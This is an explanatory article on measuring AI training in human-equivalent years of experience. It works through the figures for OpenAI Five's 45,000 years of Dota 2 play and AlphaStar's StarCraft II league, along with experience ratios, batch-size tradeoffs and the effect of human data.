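# Human-equivalent years of experience as a measure of AI learning speed

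## What a year of machine experience counts

Human-equivalent years of experience measure how much an AI system practised or read in training. The figure is the time a person would need to live through, play or read all the same material at normal speed.

Developers of game-playing systems made the measure familiar. OpenAI put the training of OpenAI Five, its system for the team video game Dota 2, at about 45,000 years of play in 10 months of real time. According to *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of its system for the strategy game StarCraft II, each agent played for up to 200 years in a 14-day run. Both systems seem to learn quickly when measured in real time but slowly when measured in years of play, since ten months is a short time for a player to go from nothing to world-class and 45,000 years is an extraordinarily long one.

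Robot makers now measure experience in the same way. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* describes a walking controller that was trained on years of simulated practice in a few hours.

### Basic terms

Most of these systems learn by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error in which the system acts, sometimes receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to reward. *GDI* (Fan, Xiao and Huang, 2021) contrasts this with supervised learning, in which the system studies examples already labelled with the right answer. The difference matters for counting experience because a reinforcement learner has to generate its own by acting, which takes time.

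In self-play, the system plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so it always has an opponent near its own level. A simulator is software that stands in for the real task, and developers can run many copies of it at once. According to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion* (2025), running thousands of simulated environments in parallel has cut training on many benchmark tasks from hours to minutes.

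Sample efficiency describes how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. *Repetition as Reinforcement* (2026), which proposes that an agent should repeat a successful attempt immediately, still lists poor sample efficiency among the key challenges that limit where reinforcement learning is useful.

The human range of a task runs from beginner to best human performer, and an AI system crosses it when it improves from one end to the other. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives the range in Go as 30 kyu, a beginner's rating, to 9 dan professional. Researchers disagree about how fast takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, would be. One piece of evidence is how quickly systems have crossed the human range in single tasks.

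### The calculation

The years come from a multiplication:

experience = parallel copies × speed relative to real time × training time

Training time here means the length of the run by an ordinary clock. Take an invented case in which a developer runs 1,000 copies of a game at normal speed for 36.5 days. Together the copies play 36,500 days, or 100 years. A hundred copies at ten times normal speed would also produce 100 years in 36.5 days, and 10,000 copies at normal speed would produce them in under four days. The learning method is the same in all of these versions; what differs is how much computing happens at once. (In practice a learner may get less out of 10,000 short streams of play than out of 1,000 longer ones, but the formula has no term for that.)

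The formula also gives a rough check on published claims. Figure mentions thousands of simulated robots but doesn't give an exact number. If 4,000 robots ran at normal speed for four hours, they would accumulate 16,000 hours of practice, a little under two years. So "years" of practice in "a few hours" is about what one should expect, even if each simulation runs at normal speed.

A run of 100 years is the combined experience of many copies, and in the example no copy plays for more than 36.5 days. The copies send their experience to a single learner, which sends its improved behaviour back to all of them. People cannot pool practice like this, so a thousand students who have each practised piano for a month do not gain the skill of one pianist who has practised for decades.

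The total also counts only the learner's contact with the task, not what it does with that experience afterwards. Many methods use experience replay, which means they store past play and train on it repeatedly, but an hour of play revisited fifty times still counts once. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) shows how much this can matter. It tests a method in which a language model first improves by trial and error with its earlier attempts in view, then trains on the record of those attempts without further contact with the environment. On a curated set of software-engineering tasks, the method solved 51.4% on the first try, against 17.7% for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with 9.6 times fewer samples from the environment. On a suite of text games, it scored higher than another standard algorithm with 57.2 times fewer samples. These ratios cover only samples,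 so they do not imply that the method needed 57 times less computation.

### Which year, and which unit

A machine year is 365.25 days of 24 hours, or about 8,766 hours of unbroken play. A person who trains full time, at 40 to 60 hours a week for 50 weeks, practises for 2,000 to 3,000 hours a year, so one machine year equals roughly three to four and a half years of full-time human practice. According to eWeek's *Boston Dynamics Trained Humanoid Robot for Millions of Hours*, Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot had millions of hours of simulated practice before the trained controller moved to the physical machine. One million hours is about 114 machine years, or between 333 and 500 years of full-time human practice.

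Some conversions use neither kind of year. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, estimates that a person would need 100 million hours to read "trillions" of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and calls this 20,000 years. That implies a year of 5,000 hours, or nearly 14 hours of reading a day. The same reading would take about 11,400 machine years of 8,760 hours each, or 40,000 years for someone who reads 2,500 hours a year. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, is more specific about the amount of text and puts the training data of the biggest AI models at tens of trillions of tokens.

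Text has no natural speed, so the hours also depend on an assumed one. Sawtell-Rickson assumed 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens a word. Developers may also record experience in games, video frames, actions or bits of information, which raise the same difficulty. Converting a count of Go games to years, for instance, requires an assumption about how long a game lasts.

Frames look safer, because a games console draws them at a fixed rate. Research on Atari games, a long-standing test for reinforcement learning, has a common conversion, which appears both in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) and in the work of Fan and Xiao (2022), in *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*:

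days of play = frames ÷ (108,000 × 2 × 24)

At 60 frames a second, half an hour of play has 108,000 frames. At that rate, 200 million frames take about 38.5 days to play, and the 100 billion frames used to train the Agent57 system take 52.7 years. According to the review, no human record took that much continuous play, as far as its authors know, because Atari games had not yet existed for 52.7 years.

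Even so, Fan and colleagues list the same Agent57 run at 57 years. They round half an hour to 100,000 frames, and the rounding alone adds more than four years. (Their printed formula has 10,000, evidently a dropped zero, which would make it 570.)

Confusion over the word "frame" can cause a larger error. Atari agents usually choose an action only on every fourth frame. *Go-Explore* (2019) warns that it can be hard to tell whether a published count includes every frame the game produced or only those on which the agent acted. Someone who mistakes 200 million acted-on frames for the full count will report 38.5 days of play instead of 154.

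In team games, the result also depends on whose experience one counts. OpenAI said an early version of OpenAI Five played 180 years of games a day, while The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) gave the total for the team's five bots as 900 years a day. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures the length of the games and the second measures the five bots' combined playing time. Comparing either with a single human player's career requires some care in choosing between them.

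### The experience ratio

A number of machine years means little without a human comparison. The experience ratio is the machine's experience divided by the experience a person needs to reach the same skill. Suppose the invented system above, with its 100 machine years, becomes as skilled as a person with 10,000 hours of practice. A hundred machine years are 876,600 hours, so the ratio is about 88.

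Machine and human experience should be converted to hours before they are compared, because a year of machine experience is 8,760 hours, while a person might practise for 2,500 hours a year. At that rate, a person reaches 10,000 hours in four years. A machine with 100 years of experience has 876,000 hours, about 88 times as many. Dividing 100 years by four years gives 25, which understates the ratio by a factor of three and a half.

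In the ratio of machine to human experience, the human figure is usually less reliable. For Dota, PC Games Insider reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman allowed up to 20,000 hours for a player to reach professional skill. That is a round estimate rather than a measurement, and halving it would double the ratio. The machine figure should be the experience the system had used when it matched the person, but developers more often publish the total at the end of the run. If the system passed the person's level halfway through, using the published total makes the ratio twice as large as it should be. No ratio can be calculated for skill beyond that of the best human player, since nobody knows how many hours a person would need to reach it.

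### Three clocks

The months and the years in the opening examples measure time in different ways, and the history of a whole field is a third measure. Figures for all three exist for StarCraft.

| Clock | What it measures | StarCraft |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Years for a whole field to move from one level of skill to another, across many systems | About 21 years, 1998 to 2018 |
| Training time | Length of one training run by an ordinary clock | 14 days |
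| Experience | Practice that the system consumed during the run | Up to 200 years per agent |

The 21-year figure comes from Korzekwa (2020) and is uncertain at both ends. He starts the count in 1998 because StarCraft programmers told him that a bot able to beat a new player was probably feasible from the game's release. He ends it with AlphaStar's win over a strong professional, which does not establish that the system was better than every human. The rows also cover different ranges of progress. AlphaStar's 14 days began with an agent that had already learned from records of human games, so they exclude the progress from complete beginner to that level.

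Calendar time is the right measure of how much warning the world would get between passable and superhuman systems, because it includes the research, the failed ideas and the wait for better hardware. It varies greatly by task. AI Impacts (2020) estimates around 50 years for chess and over 30 for Go, but only 3 for going from untrained to trained human level on ImageNet, a test of image classification.

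Training time matters to a developer who has a working method and wants to know how soon the next system will be ready. It leaves out the work of developing the method, which may have taken decades. Experience measures how much practice the method requires, which helps in judging whether it could work on a task that nobody can run in a thousand copies at once.

### Fast learning, or slow learning in parallel

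These systems can be considered fast or slow learners, depending on whether speed is measured in calendar time or in experience. They reach professional level in weeks or months, which is fast if experience is treated as an input that developers can buy in bulk, like electricity. But they learn far less from each hour of experience than a person does, which is harder to notice because parallel hardware runs many of those hours at once.

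OpenAI's own account of the Dota project supports both views. OpenAI wrote that the need for massive amounts of experience can be impractical to meet outside games and simulators. It added that this limitation may be less serious than it sounds, because the same training system had taught a robotic hand to turn a block using only simulated training. Much of the disagreement is about how many important tasks have a simulator good enough for this to work.

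Direct comparisons between people and machines on unfamiliar games give the clearest support for the view that machines learn slowly from experience. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) compared 300 people with DDQN, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on 90 simple Atari-style games. People typically learned a game in a few minutes, or several hundred actions. Each learner's efficiency score was the share of a game's levels it completed, multiplied by the number of levels it completed per step of play. People scored more than 100 times higher than DDQN on 67 of the 90 games, and more than 10,000 times higher on 22. In one game, where the player must find a key and reach a door while avoiding monsters, people could finish within 500 steps. DDQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels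 and had not reached the fifth after a million.

Experience is counted in steps, so neither hardware speed nor the number of copies can explain the gap, but prior knowledge can explain a good part of it. A person new to a game already knows what keys, doors and enemies are, which Tsividis and colleagues attribute to evolution, development and culture, while DDQN starts by pressing buttons at random. To see how much this mattered, they built an agent with built-in assumptions about objects, causes and goals, and gave it a symbolic description of each game instead of the raw picture. Its learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human figure on 79 of the 90 games. A large experience ratio can therefore reflect the machine's lack of prior knowledge as well as slow learning, and the count of years cannot separate the two.

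## OpenAI Five: 45,000 years of Dota

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and each team tries to destroy the other's base. Games last about 45 minutes on average. Players see only the parts of the map near their own team's units and buildings, so they have to infer much of what their opponents are doing. OpenAI Five controlled a whole team with five copies of one neural network. The network started from random parameters and learned through self-play, without records of human games.

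### Where the 45,000 years come from

In April 2019, OpenAI announced that OpenAI Five had played 45,000 years of Dota, at an average of 250 years a day. That rate implies 180 days of training, but the run had lasted ten months. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that restarts and reversed changes spread the 180 days of training over ten months. Averaged over all 296 days from start to shutdown, the rate would be about 152 years a day.

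The rate was lower at first. In June 2018, OpenAI reported 180 years a day. By late August, when the system played at The International, Dota's annual world championship, it had about 10,000 years of experience. It gained the other 35,000 afterwards. OpenAI had already committed most of the project's computing power to this one model, so it could only give the model more experience by training it for longer.

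In the system Berner and colleagues describe, the games ran at about half normal speed, although PC Games Insider and other news outlets reported in 2018 that the bots played at a vastly accelerated rate. Slowing the games let the team run slightly more than twice as many at once, which produced more play in total. Total experience is the number of copies multiplied by speed and time, so running at about half speed has to be offset by more copies.

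Playing 250 years of Dota in a day would take about 91,000 games running around the clock at normal speed, or about 183,000 at half speed. This fits the hardware, since Berner and colleagues list between 80,000 and 172,800 processors for running games. The 2018 rate of 180 years a day would take about 131,000 simultaneous games at half speed, which also fits the 128,000 processor cores OpenAI reported. Each core seems to have run roughly one game at less than normal speed.

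### What skill the training bought

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Eight months earlier, after 10,000 years of play, it had lost both of its games at The International. According to OpenAI, the April version beat the August version in 99.9% of games.

OpenAI Five could have had a weakness that its two wins over one team didn't expose, so OpenAI let the public play against it for four days to look for one. Berner and colleagues counted 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them and lost the other 42 to 29 teams. The wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, sometimes before play had really begun. Without those games, the win rate is still 99.0%.

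The system achieved all this in a reduced version of Dota. Both teams chose their heroes from a pool of 17 instead of the full game's 117, and OpenAI removed the items that let one player control several units at a time. Hand-written rules, rather than the network, decided the order in which heroes bought items and abilities, which items they kept in reserve, and how to use the courier that carries items around the map. The network also received the visible state of the game all at once, as about 16,000 numbers, while a person has to click around the map to find the same information. Its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, only slightly faster than the typical human visual reaction time of about 250 milliseconds.

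Training had slowed very little when OpenAI expanded the hero pool from 5 to 18, and the team expected the same for larger pools. OpenAI then spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. The new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of Dota players and were still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match with OG. OpenAI had not investigated the cause, but suggested that the network might be too small, that the larger pool might need better matchmaking, or that the new heroes might need more time to catch up with the old ones.

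Berner and colleagues had seen more encouraging results in a small experiment, where early progress with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. They warned that the slowdown could get worse later in training, and the attempt at 25 heroes is some evidence that it does. The 45,000 years of experience were enough for very strong play with 17 heroes, but nobody knows how many years all 117 would require.

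### Compared with a professional player

Greg Brockman's estimate of 20,000 hours to reach professional skill is the top of his range. BGR's *AI Bots From A Lab Backed By Elon Musk* gives the bottom as at least 12,000 hours. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years are about 394 million hours, so the experience ratio is about 20,000 using the higher estimate and about 33,000 using the lower one.

Brockman also said that the bots played 100 human lifetimes of experience every day. At 180 years a day, they played about 1.58 million hours, which is 79 to 131 times the estimated practice it takes to turn professional. 100 is therefore a fair round number if "lifetime" means that amount of practice. It is far too high for whole human lives, since 180 years is only a little over two lives of 80 years each.

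Counting the length of the games seems more sensible than counting each hero's playing time separately, which would raise the ratio fivefold, to between about 100,000 and 164,000. The network did learn from all five heroes, while a human player learns from one. But teammates in Dota share what they can see, so the five copies received nearly identical information at each moment. Five hours of hero time from the same hour of a game are therefore worth much less than five hours from different games.

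A bigger problem is that OpenAI Five reached professional level before it had played all 45,000 years, although the match record only roughly shows when. It lost at The International in August 2018, won all three games against the professional team Team Lithium in October, and won all seven games against two more professional teams the following January and February. By August it had played 10,000 years, which would give a ratio between 4,400 and 7,300. The ratio for reaching professional level in this run therefore lies somewhere between those values and the 20,000 to 33,000 for the full 45,000 years.

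Human knowledge also reduced the amount of play the system needed. Besides rewarding the network for winning, OpenAI gave it points for things that players track, such as killing enemy heroes and collecting gold. Team members chose these rewards from their knowledge of the game. In an earlier experiment on one-against-one Dota, a bot rewarded only for winning or losing trained about ten times more slowly than one given the extra rewards, and reached only semi-professional level. Without those rewards, the total for the five-a-side game could have been much higher.

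### Rerun: the same skill for a fifth of the computing

The first run also reached its final skill inefficiently. Valve, which makes Dota, kept changing the game, and OpenAI kept adding heroes, items and network inputs. Starting again after each change would have taken too long, so the team developed methods, which it called surgery, for transferring the trained network to the altered game or to a larger network with little or no loss of skill. OpenAI performed more than twenty surgeries, and much of the 45,000 years went into playing versions of the game that had been replaced by the end.

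To find out how this had affected training, Berner and colleagues trained a second system, called Rerun, from scratch, using only the final game version and the final network design. Training took about two months, from 18 May to 12 July 2019. (The paper's main text gives the end date as 12 June, apparently by mistake.) Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of computing to train the network, compared with 770 for OpenAI Five up to the match with OG. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations a second. When the team stopped training, Rerun was beating the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games and was still improving.

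OpenAI did not publish Rerun's experience in years. If experience is proportional to computing, Rerun had 150/770 of 45,000 years, or about 9,000. That assumption is approximate and probably makes the estimate too high. OpenAI said the April version had used eight times as much computing as the August version, but it had only 4.5 times as much experience. The network had become much larger in late August, so each later year of play took about twice as much computing to learn from. Rerun used the larger network throughout, and at the later rate its 150 petaflop/s-days would amount to about 7,500 years.

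The published training schedule provides another check. Rerun improved its network in small steps called updates, each based on a batch of 983,040 timesteps of play. A timestep is four frames of the game, or 0.133 seconds. The paper groups the updates into iterations of 32, so one iteration used about 49 days of play. The last column below multiplies this figure by the number of iterations. The skill ratings use TrueSkill, a scale on which random play scores 0 and the version that beat OG scores 254. A lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games.

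| Day of training | Iterations | Skill rating | Estimated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 15,000 | 210 | 2,000 years |
| 20 | 23,000 | 232 | 3,100 years |
| 33 | 43,000 | 245 | 5,700 years |
| 42 | 54,000 | 258 | 7,200 years |

Rerun passed the rating of the version that beat the champions after between 5,700 and 7,200 years of experience. If it had kept the same pace for all 55 days, it would have finished with about 9,400. The estimates are close enough to put the whole run between 7,000 and 9,500 years.

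With 7,500 to 9,000 years of play, the experience ratio falls to between about 3,300 and 6,600. This is a better measure of how much practice the learning method needed, because it leaves out most of the play used to work out how to train the system. But Rerun's designers already knew from the first run which network, inputs and settings to use. A developer facing a new game would need at least some of the additional play to work this out.

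### How more experience saved time

Part of the remaining ratio came from a deliberate choice to use more play in order to train faster. Updates have to happen one after another, because each starts from the network that the last one produced. But the play in a batch can be generated in parallel, so a developer with more machines can collect a larger batch in the same time. A larger batch gives a more reliable indication of how to change the network, so the system can reach a given skill in fewer updates, though it usually needs more play in total.

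Berner and colleagues measured this tradeoff between play and time in a set of smaller runs. They compared batches of 122,880 timesteps with batches eight times larger, the size Rerun used. With the smaller batch, the system needed about 2.5 times as many updates, and so 2.5 times as long, to reach a rating of 175. The larger batch used eight times as much play per update, so it used about 3.2 times as much play in total (8 ÷ 2.5). They estimated that Rerun would have taken five months instead of two with the smaller batch, and probably longer, because the benefit of large batches seemed to grow as the system improved.

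McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, had already proposed a formula for this exchange:

(S ÷ S_min − 1) × (E ÷ E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of updates a run needs to reach a chosen level of performance, and E is the number of examples it processes on the way, which for a game means the amount of play. S_min is the fewest updates that could be enough, however large the batch, and E_min is the least play that could be enough, however slow the training. A run cannot reach both minimums because the two brackets must multiply to one, so shrinking either makes the other grow.

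The turning point is the critical batch size, C, which equals E_min ÷ S_min. Because the amount of play is the batch size B multiplied by the number of updates, the formula can be rewritten as a pair of equations:

S = S_min × (1 + C ÷ B)

E = E_min × (1 + B ÷ C)

When B is much smaller than C, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of updates and adds little to the total play. When B is much larger than C, doubling the batch nearly doubles the total play and barely reduces the number of updates. At B = C, a run needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum amount of play.

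The reason is that each example in a batch gives only a noisy estimate of the best change to the network, and the average over a small batch can still be far off. Averaging over more examples brings the estimate closer, but once it is nearly right, further examples barely improve it.

Applying the formula to the Dota test gives a critical batch size of about 270,000 timesteps early in training. Rerun's batch was 3.7 times that size. At this stage it would have needed only about 27% more updates than the minimum, but 4.7 times the minimum amount of play. OpenAI was using extra experience to train faster, and an even larger batch would have added little speed.

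This calculation has weak points. Berner and colleagues did not tune the learning rate (the size of each change to the network) separately for each batch size, which may have made large batches look worse than they were. McCandlish and colleagues fitted their curve to one-against-one Dota but lacked the computing power to do so for the five-a-side game. They found that the critical batch size grows as a system improves. In one-against-one Dota it was about 50,000 observations early in training and averaged 3 million over the run. For five-a-side Dota they treated the batch size in use as a lower limit on the critical batch size. If that was right for most of the run, the system used at most twice the minimum amount of play.

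They supported that limit with the gradient noise scale, which measures how much the gradient varies between examples in a batch and takes much less computation than a full set of training runs. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) argues that this method rests on strong assumptions, and proposes measuring the critical batch size directly with a small amount of extra training. That objection applies to the estimate for the five-a-side game, but it matters less for the formula, which McCandlish and colleagues checked against complete training runs on several other tasks.

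Even the less favourable figure leaves most of the gap between machine and human unexplained. If OpenAI had been willing to wait indefinitely, and the early factor of 4.7 had applied throughout, Rerun would still have needed about 700 to 1,400 times as much play as a person, instead of 3,300 to 6,600 times.

The same work helps explain how the total could grow so large without the run taking decades. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale for Dota was roughly a thousand times that of Atari games, but the number of updates needed to train an agent did not increase as much. They tentatively suggested that much of the extra computing for more powerful systems could therefore run in parallel. On that view, a harder task mainly requires larger batches, which take more machines and more experience but little more time.

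### Why the system could not reuse its play

Berner and colleagues tested whether the system could learn from less play by reusing it. They cut the number of machines that ran games but kept the same number updating the network, so the system used each piece of play more often. Using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. In the most extreme run, which used each piece about six times on average, the system appeared to level off below a rating of 75, compared with about 105 for a simple hand-written bot that can beat beginners but not amateurs.

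Reuse therefore saved very little experience. A system that uses each piece of experience twice but needs twice as many updates consumes the same amount of new play and takes twice as long. With three uses and twice the updates, it consumes a third less. Some of the slowdown may have come from less varied data, since fewer machines also meant fewer games at once, but the experiment did not separate the two effects.

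The learning algorithm also worked best on data from the current version of the network, because older play reflects choices that the network might no longer make. At first, OpenAI waited for a whole game to finish before learning from it, by which time the data could be several hours and thousands of updates old. Updates based on such old data were often useless or harmful. The final system sent in data about every 30 seconds of game time. Although the training run lasted months, delaying the data by a few more minutes slowed learning significantly.

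OpenAI Five used each moment of play about once, soon after it happened, and then discarded it. This was a property of its algorithm rather than of machine learning in general, and methods that later succeeded on Atari games reuse stored play many times. Berner and colleagues took the result as a sign that their method used experience inefficiently, and named better use of game data as a major area for future research. OpenAI had similarly called reducing the amount of experience "a next challenge" for reinforcement learning at the time of the OG match.

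## AlphaStar: 200 years per agent, thousands per league

AlphaStar started by copying human players, unlike OpenAI Five, which started from random play. It then practised in a league of agents that learned by playing one another. Both the human games and the league make AlphaStar's years of experience harder to count.

In a standard StarCraft II match, two players each gather resources, build a base and an army, and try to destroy the other's buildings. Neither can see what the other is doing without sending units to look. Each plays one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies, and most professionals specialise in one.

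### Two versions of AlphaStar

The familiar figure of 200 years refers to the version of AlphaStar that DeepMind announced in January 2019. It played only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map. In December 2018 it beat two professionals 5–0 each, first Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who normally plays Zerg, and then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a Protoss specialist.

An agent that plays 200 years in 14 days needs the equivalent of about 5,200 games running non-stop at normal speed. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) quotes an explanation from DeepMind that 200 years, or about 10 million ten-minute games, was the most any agent in the league played. The total for the league is unpublished. The 200 years may also leave out earlier training. In October 2019, DeepMind said that one change in the next version was that its league started only from agents trained on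 human games, not from agents left over from past experiments.

The October version played all three races under tighter restrictions and reached Grandmaster, the top league of human players. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report training twelve agents at once for 44 days. Three were main agents, one for each race, which tried to beat every opponent. The other nine were exploiters, which looked for weaknesses in the main agents or the whole league. The league regularly added frozen copies of its agents as new opponents and ended with almost 900.

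The paper gives no total in years. A 2026 LessWrong post that disputes Steven Byrnes's reading of the gap between brains and AI estimates one from the paper's other numbers:

12 agents × 25,000 new steps a second × 0.369 seconds a step × 44 days ≈ 13,300 years

A step is one round of observing the game and choosing an action. The multiplication is correct, but its inputs need some interpretation:

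- **New steps.** Vinyals and colleagues report that each agent's learner processed about 50,000 steps a second and that it "replayed" incoming data twice. The post takes this to mean that the learner used each step twice, so half of the 50,000 were new. If it means two replays after a first use, only a third were new and the total falls to about 8,900 years. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, a study from the technology company Tencent, made the same reading as the post and also arrived at about 25,000.
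- **Processing rate.** The 50,000 may be slightly high. An earlier version of the Tencent paper worked backwards from the number of saved opponents and got about 46,000, which would lower the total to 12,300 years.
- **Length of a step.** The 0.369 seconds is an average, which the post applies to every agent on every day of training. Agents that acted more often would have played fewer years.
- **Running time.** The estimate assumes full speed for all 44 days. The games ran on preemptible processors, which a cloud provider can take back at any time, so there may have been interruptions.

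The hardware could have produced the estimated amount of play. Each agent had 16,000 matches running at once and processed 25,000 steps per second. At 0.369 seconds of game time per step, that is about 9,200 seconds of play every second. The matches would therefore have run at a little under 60% of normal speed, similar to OpenAI's slowed-down Dota games. The total is most likely 12,000 to 13,000 years, with 8,900 as a less likely reading.

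### One agent's experience or the whole league's

Dividing 13,300 years among twelve agents gives each about 1,100 years. This smaller number is better suited to comparing AlphaStar with a person, because a professional's practice time doesn't include the hours of strong opponents, even though the professional learns a great deal from them. The Protoss main agent is a single network that played Protoss for about 1,100 years, so its nearest human counterpart is one Protoss player.

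The main agents would probably have gained less from those 1,100 years without the rest of the league. An agent that plays only its latest self can go in circles, learning to beat one strategy while forgetting how to beat another. Exploiters kept finding such gaps. In smaller test runs, the main agents reached a rating of 1,540 without exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds. (Han and colleagues suspect that more games against past versions of the main agent could have replaced the league exploiters, but they did not test this at AlphaStar's scale.)

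The exploiters also show how one agent's experience can speed up another's learning. They periodically restarted from the network that had only copied human games. Han and colleagues deduce that league exploiters did so about every two days on average, enough time for one agent to play roughly 50 years. The league exploiters still improved over the run, and Han and colleagues infer that they could quickly become competitive with main agents that had never been reset. Fifty years of play was apparently enough against strong opponents, though those opponents had needed far more to reach that level.

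The league total is therefore the right measure of the experience that went into producing AlphaStar, while the figure per agent is better for comparing it with one player. Neither figure measures the experience behind one race. The league's play doesn't divide neatly by race, because the Protoss agent also learned from Terran and Zerg opponents, so a third of the total (about 4,400 years) wouldn't measure it either.

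### Experience borrowed from people

Before the league began, the network learned to predict human actions in 971,000 recorded games. The LessWrong post estimates that these contain about 18.5 years of play, at ten minutes a game. But each recording has two players, and the league estimate counts each player's experience separately, so the comparable figure is 37 years if DeepMind used both sides of every game.

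The players were all in roughly the top 22%. DeepMind then trained the network further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, near professional level. Those games total about 2,700 hours, or around a year of full-time practice. This extra training raised the network's win rate against one of the game's built-in opponents from 87% to 96% in Protoss games.

The years of recordings understate how much human experience AlphaStar drew on. A good player's game reflects thousands of hours of earlier play, as well as openings that other players worked out over years and passed on. AlphaStar benefited from that experience without having to play those earlier games. It continued to do so during league training, when DeepMind penalised agents for playing too differently from the network trained on human games and sometimes rewarded main agents for following human openings.

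Vinyals and colleagues tested how much human data mattered in a simplified setting, with one map and only Protoss. An agent trained without human data reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" computer opponent. Imitation alone reached 936, and the full combination reached 1,540. The reinforcement learning runs lasted 10 billion steps, or roughly 60 to 120 years of play at AlphaStar's usual pace. Nobody knows how many years AlphaStar would have needed without human games, or whether it would have succeeded.

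### What the league years bought

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official online matchmaking system, at three stages of training. The ratings below use Battle.net's own scale, which is similar to the Elo scale in chess. The figures in the experience column come from spreading the 13,300-year estimate evenly over the 44 days.

| Stage | League experience | Average rating | Position among ranked players |
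|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | None | 3,699 | Top 16% |
| After 27 days | About 8,200 years | Not stated | Top 0.5% |
| After 44 days | About 13,300 years | About 6,050 | Top 0.15% |

The paper's headline claim, "above 99.8%", is a cautious rounding of the last result, which was in the top 0.15%. Europe had about 90,000 ranked players, so that is roughly the top 135 people. The middle result may be too low because DeepMind stopped that test while the rating was still rising.

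AlphaStar surpassed 84% of ranked players by imitating at most 37 years of recorded play. More than 99% of its counted experience came from the later training that raised it above that level. This training moved it up only a small range of percentiles, but the gain in skill was large. The final version should win practically every game against the version that only imitated people, according to the formula Vinyals and colleagues use to convert ratings into win probabilities.

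Tencent's TStarBot-X suggests that strong play in a narrower version of the game needs much less experience. Han and colleagues trained it for 57 days, generating new play at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. If its steps lasted about as long as AlphaStar's, its whole league played roughly 240 years of games. It beat two Grandmaster players 7–0 and 4–1, but it played only Zerg against Zerg on one map and could see the map without moving a camera. It also faced only four human opponents, too few to establish its rank.

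Part of the saving came from adding more human knowledge. When Han and colleagues copied AlphaStar's method at their smaller scale, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within days. Their improved version started some exploiters from particular human strategies and gave the main agent a few hand-written rules. One rule concerned which building to upgrade to produce a unit effective against certain flying enemies. A person can learn this from the game's instructions and a few matches, while a network may need an enormous number of games to discover it.

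### Two decades, two years and six weeks

StarCraft also shows how much the apparent speed depends on when the clock starts. The table below adds the October version to the three clocks and again uses the 21 years from *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020).

| Clock | January version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | About 21 years, 1998 to 2018 | About ten months more |
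| Training time | 14 days | 44 days |
| Experience of one agent | Up to 200 years | About 1,100 years |
| Experience of the league | Unpublished | About 13,300 years |

Progress over the 21 years was very uneven. Citing a 2016 review, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues write that earlier bots had not beaten even high-level casual players. DeepMind and Blizzard, which makes StarCraft, announced their project in November 2016, and AlphaStar beat TLO in December 2018. Much of the progress from amateur to professional level therefore came in about two years of research. Even in November 2018, Vinyals, who co-led the project, said it was "still a bit early" when asked whether the system could play that day.

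### Was it the same skill?

An experience ratio is meaningful only if the person and the machine have reached the same skill, which is doubtful for the January version of AlphaStar. It read a list of everything visible across the map, while a person has to move a camera to find it. It averaged about 280 actions a minute against MaNa's 390, but these averages don't show when the actions happened.

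Korzekwa found that MaNa's fastest moments often came from rapid key presses that had little effect on the game, while AlphaStar's came in battle. In every game it won against MaNa, AlphaStar sustained nearly 500 or more precise actions a minute for at least five seconds. Korzekwa could not confidently find a human player who exceeded 400 to 450 in combat. DeepMind argued that AlphaStar won through better decisions rather than speed. Korzekwa thinks speed was probably the main reason, though he considers the question hard to settle. If he is right, AlphaStar spent some of its 200 years learning a kind of control that people cannot acquire with any amount of practice.

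The October version supports a better comparison because its skill was much closer to the kind that a professional acquires. It had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. TLO, who co-wrote the paper, approved these limits. Its Protoss agent was rated 6,275, close to TLO's 6,336. Some differences remained, such as its ability to select units anywhere on the map.

### Is AlphaStar 2,500 times slower than a person?

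One argument against the early arrival of human-level AI is that people learn StarCraft II more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar. The calculation divides 60,000 years of self-play by about 23 years of continuous play, the total for a person who plays 16 hours a day from birth and turns professional at 35. The result is about 2,570. The human figure is deliberately far too high, so the true ratio should be even larger.

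The 60,000-year figure doesn't appear in DeepMind's announcements or in the paper, and it is more than four times the 13,300-year estimate. Three hundred agents with 200 years each would produce it, but 200 years was the January maximum, not an average. The next table repeats the division with better-supported totals. Its last column replaces the 23 years with 10,000 hours, an assumed round number.

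| Machine experience | Ratio to 23 years of continuous play | Ratio to 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January agent, 200 years | 9 | 175 |
| October agent, 1,100 years | 48 | 970 |
| October league, 13,300 years | 570 | 11,700 |
| Claimed total, 60,000 years | 2,570 | 52,600 |

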